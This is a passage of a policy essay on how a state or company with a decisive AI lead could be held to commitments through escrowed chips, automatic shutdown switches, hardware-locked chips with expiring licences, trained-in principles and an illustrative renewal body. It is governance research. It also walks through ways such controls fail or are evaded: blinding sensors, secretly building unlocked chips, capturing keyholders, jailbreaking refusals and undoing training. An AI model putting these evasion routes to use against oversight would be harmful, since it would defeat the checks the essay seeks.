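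The first mover could also be a government, or a company that a government controls. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. If one company had a decisive lead, the government would have no equally good alternative. That would give the company more bargaining power, but it would also give the government a strong reason to take the company over.

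## How an AI first mover could be held to an expiry date or amendment route

A first mover with a decisive lead might be able to ignore the courts and do without most of its staff, so researchers have looked for commitment devices that rely on neither. Nobody has yet built one that could make a powerful state keep its promises, and any such device would have to be in place before the lead became decisive.

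### Chips held abroad

The simplest device is a deposit. Patell and Guest consider an escrow, in which an independent third party holds assets that the United States would forfeit if it used AI to dominate its rivals. If the deposit had a return date, an aggressive government could wait until it got its assets back. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control. It could leave them there indefinitely because it could still use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

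The host would decide whether there had been a breach. Rivals could inspect the host's data centres and count the chips there, but they would also need to know how many chips the United States had at home. The power shift problem applies too, since a country with powerful AI might soon be able to make many more chips. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the American economy, or include things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

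The first mover might also try to take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on a rival, so the first mover would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. The main weakness is probably that the host might not be willing to destroy the chips. Doing so would anger the strongest state in the world for another country's sake, and the first mover could offer the host a share of the gains for doing nothing.

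### Assets that lock themselves

An automatic device does not depend on anyone's willingness to act. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to crucial military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike, an attack intended to prevent retaliation. The shutdown could be temporary or permanent. They call this automatic degradation and compare it to snapback, which restored sanctions on Iran unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

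Whoever can fool the sensors controls the device. The United States might blind them, and an enemy might fake the signs of an American attack to disable American defences. Rivals would have to inspect the sensors and the switch, and confirm that there was no spare power supply. Someone authorised to cancel the lock could stop a false alarm, but the first mover would then pressure that person.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, notes that outsiders can understand a simple device more easily than they can an intelligent agent. But a simple device cannot represent most of the agreements people would want to make, and it can misfire. Automated nuclear warning systems have contributed to mistaken near-launches because of details such as unusual weather.

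### Chips that enforce agreed rules

A nuclear inspector can tell power station fuel from bomb material, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace separating permitted computations from prohibited ones. One response is to have the chips do the checking. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work.

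1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which can read everything going in or out.
2. The second processor holds a set of rules, such as a limit on the computing power used to train one model, and blocks operations that would break them.
3. It accepts new rules only if an agreed group has signed them with cryptographic keys. The group could be the owner alone or several governments.
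4. The rules expire, perhaps every three months. Unless the owner installs a newly signed version, the chip stops working or allows only a short list of basic uses.
5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. It can also ruin the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

The expiry date matters because the owner controls which messages reach the chip. The owner could block an order to stop but could not forge a licence to continue. Petrie and colleagues therefore consider an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. Parliament gained a similar advantage over William III by granting him the customs revenue only for limited terms, so it did not have to enforce an order to stop collecting it.

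Rivals would have to trust both how the devices are designed and how they are made. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be public. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that inspectors could extensively test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 altered devices. But a single altered device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system, and the chance of picking that one would be only 0.1%.

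The technology is immature. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says off-switches built into chips still need research, and calls approval of training runs by several parties speculative because nobody has a prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to spread them widely enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to five years for chips that run only workloads a verifier has approved, but warns that the verifier might need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), most makers of high-performance chips appear to neglect basic security practices, such as asking outside experts to attack their designs. Fixing a flaw could require replacing millions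 of expensive chips.

A state that can make its own chips could also leave the agreement gradually by producing ordinary ones.

### Monitoring or locks

Aarne and Petrie think it might be safer if the chips only reported what their owners do and didn't block anything. A state that secretly learned to defeat the locks could break the rules while the locks still bound its rivals. If changes required everyone's signature, that state could also stop its rivals from loosening their own restrictions. With monitoring alone, the rivals could start racing as soon as they detected a breach.

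In their model of two rival powers, keeping an agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning a race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first would otherwise win, neither power gains by breaking it as long as

W × (1 − c) × p < 1

With W at 1.5 and c at 10%, p has to be below 74%. That seems achievable between fairly equal rivals if they can detect breaches quickly. But a first mover with a decisive lead would have a p close to 100%, which would put the left side at about 1.35. It would break the agreement even in full view of everyone. Monitoring might therefore be enough during the race, but making the winner keep the agreement would take something stronger.

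### Principles built into the AI itself

Developers write documents called model specifications, or constitutions, that set out how an AI system should behave, and then train the system to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into these documents. The system would then refuse requests to help dominate another country. If it refused reliably, it could restrain a ruler much as Pinochet's police and fellow commanders restrained him, except that the ruler might control how developers train the system.

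Such refusals are not reliable yet, because users keep finding ways to get AI systems to do things their developers prohibited. Even a system that refuses to design weapons might help with ordinary research that somebody later turns into a weapon.

Verification is even harder. Rivals would need to know that the system refuses, that nobody has retrained it since they tested it, and that no secret data centre holds another powerful system. Anyone with access to a model's weights can undo this kind of training cheaply. Petrie and colleagues think their chips could in principle record how a developer trained a model. But they describe proving that a model learned to follow a particular constitution as an open problem, especially without revealing the developer's secrets.

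### The successor problem

AI systems already help to build their successors, so a bound system may help to build an unbound one. An AI system could also get around the other devices by designing chips without locks or weapons without automatic switches.

Patell and Guest consider training each system to help with a successor only if the successor will have the same guarantee. Each generation would then have to pass the guarantee on intact. If each had a 95% chance of doing so, the guarantee would have only a 60% chance of lasting ten generations. Even at 99%, the chance would be about 90%. The developers could also build a successor using an older system that never had the guarantee.

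A guarantee that did survive would also be dangerous, because developers want to be able to correct an AI system that has picked up the wrong goals, and this method is designed to make part of its behaviour hard to correct. Someone could use it to lock in malicious principles as easily as respect for sovereignty.

Licensing the chips avoids some of this. If any very large computation needs a licence, the rule also covers successor systems, whatever anyone trained them to do. The rule would protect less as developers learned to train powerful systems with fewer chips, or with chips spread across many small sites.

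### A two-year licence, step by step

The following design adapts Aarne and Petrie's scheme for updating the rules on chips. The details and numbers are illustrative.

1. Before its lead is secure, the first mover agrees to run its largest systems only on locked chips. Other countries inspect its data centres and the world's chip factories.
2. A renewal body has five members, each with a signing key in a different country. The first mover chooses at most one of them.
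3. Any three members can renew the first mover's authority on the existing terms, and any four can amend the terms.
4. No renewal can last longer than two years.
5. The chips receive the licence a month at a time. These instalments continue until the two years are up unless three members vote to suspend them.
6. If the licence runs out, the chips still allow a list of approved uses, such as running existing medical software, but not the largest systems.

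Suppose domination is worth 100 to the first mover, it loses 40 for each year without its largest systems, and it needs three years to build enough unlocked chips. If it rejected the body's terms on the renewal date without having prepared, it would lose 120, so it would do better to accept them. But if it started building in secret just after a renewal, it would need only one more year when the licence ran out, and would lose only 40 by refusing.

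If inspectors discovered the work after two months, the members could suspend the licence, and the last instalment might run out a month later. The first mover would be without its largest systems for two years and nine months and lose 110, so it would have reason to comply. But if AI had cut the building time to two years, the first mover would lose only 70, even with equally quick detection. The design therefore depends on watching chip factories at least as much as on the expiry date, and it stops working once the first mover can replace its chips fast enough.

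**Someone might capture the body.** The first mover might bribe or threaten members into renewing its licence whatever it did. Hostile members might refuse to renew it on any terms, hoping to catch up or extract concessions. Suppose each member independently has a 20% chance of being controlled by the first mover and a 10% chance of being hostile.

| Signatures needed to renew | Chance that the first mover's allies can renew alone | Chance that hostile members can block renewal |
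|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | Under 0.01% |
| Three | 6% | 1% |
| Four | 0.7% | 8% |
| All five | 0.03% | 41% |

Three signatures protect fairly well against both dangers, but a first mover that can intimidate one member can probably intimidate several. If the members always gave way together, the chance of capture would be 20% however many signatures the rule required. Members should therefore come from countries that have something to lose from a bad renewal and have different reasons from one another to resist pressure.

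Aarne and Petrie similarly make it easier to extend old rules than to adopt new ones, so that no single member can extract concessions by threatening to block the whole system. This also means that after everyone has agreed on stricter terms, a few members could cheat by secretly signing an extension of the old ones for the first mover to use in some of its data centres. A possible remedy is to keep each member's key in a device that numbers every licence and will not sign two for the same period, though the details still need research.

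**The trigger could fire by mistake** if members lost their keys or a war stopped them from meeting. If each renewal had a 2% chance of failing by accident, the chance of at least one failure in twenty years would be 18%. An enemy might also block the monthly instalments just before attacking. Sending several instalments in advance would prevent a short interruption from shutting anything down, but would also let the first mover keep operating for longer after a suspension.

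The list of approved uses makes an accident less harmful. It also gives hostile members less leverage, because the first mover loses less in a lapse. But this smaller loss also weakens the limit. If the approved uses were so generous that the first mover lost only 10 a year in a lapse, it would lose at most 30 by refusing the body's terms and building its own chips, and it could gain 100.

### Binding someone to a review or to a policy

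A chip that can hold a first mover to a rule can do so even if the rule turns out to be bad. For example, a permanent ban on models above a certain size would still block them if they turned out to be safe and useful for curing diseases, and it would not help if much smaller models turned out to be dangerous. The only permanent part of the two-year licence is the requirement that people outside the first mover's control reconsider its authority, so they can correct mistakes in the other terms.

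A guaranteed review can still lock in who conducts it. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, the manufacturer loads the approvers' public keys into each device during assembly. One chip design that Ansari reviews stores the keys in memory that nobody can rewrite. If the approvers became corrupt, the owner could be stuck with them for as long as it needed those chips. Members of a renewal body should therefore serve limited terms, and it should be possible to replace their keys without the keyholders' consent.

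Aarne and Petrie also consider rules about future rules. They doubt that anyone could write a precise ban on rules that unfairly favour particular states. A maximum licence length should be much easier to enforce, because a chip only has to compare dates. They describe another option, a ratchet, which would let rules loosen but never tighten. This would protect chip owners from new demands but stop everyone from responding to newly discovered dangers, so it suits the first mover better than the people the first mover might threaten.

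Technology for making binding commitments could also help extortionists. Patell and Guest worry that if the United States could make unbreakable commitments, its adversaries might coerce it into making unreasonable ones. A state that cannot bind itself is partly protected from such demands. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* is more hopeful, because checking a complicated commitment often requires the other side's cooperation, which a trading partner will gladly give but the target of a threat may refuse. Simple destructive devices are the exception, since they can make a threat believable without the target's help.

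### Whether anyone should build these devices

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their chips is technically feasible, though early versions might be less secure and enforce only simple rules. They want research to start well before governments need the results, and expect even partial success to help, for example by protecting AI models from theft. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would currently accept such a loss of sovereignty, and far from obvious that it should.

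The chipmaker Nvidia opposes building chips that can be disabled remotely. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such controls a gift to hackers and cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a back door for itself. Researchers found serious flaws in the device. Nvidia has a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers, but its objection is a good one. A public design with several keyholders would address the fear of a secret back door, but one undiscovered flaw could still affect every chip.

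Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states will refuse to give anyone that much power over them. Ansari also argues that the locks do not have to be unbreakable, since it may be enough, as with nuclear inspections, that breaking them always leaves evidence. That evidence would help while other countries could still respond to a breach, but not against a first mover that no longer cared whether they noticed.

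American lawmakers are considering a far more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to verify the location of advanced chips to stop smugglers from taking them to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In mid-November 2026, the act was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill.

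Critics fear that the Chip Security Act could lead to further controls. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, notes that the act would have officials assess whether chips need more mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch. Supporters reply in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the text rules out reading it as requiring one. The two-year licence would need something very close to the kill switch that supporters promise not to create.
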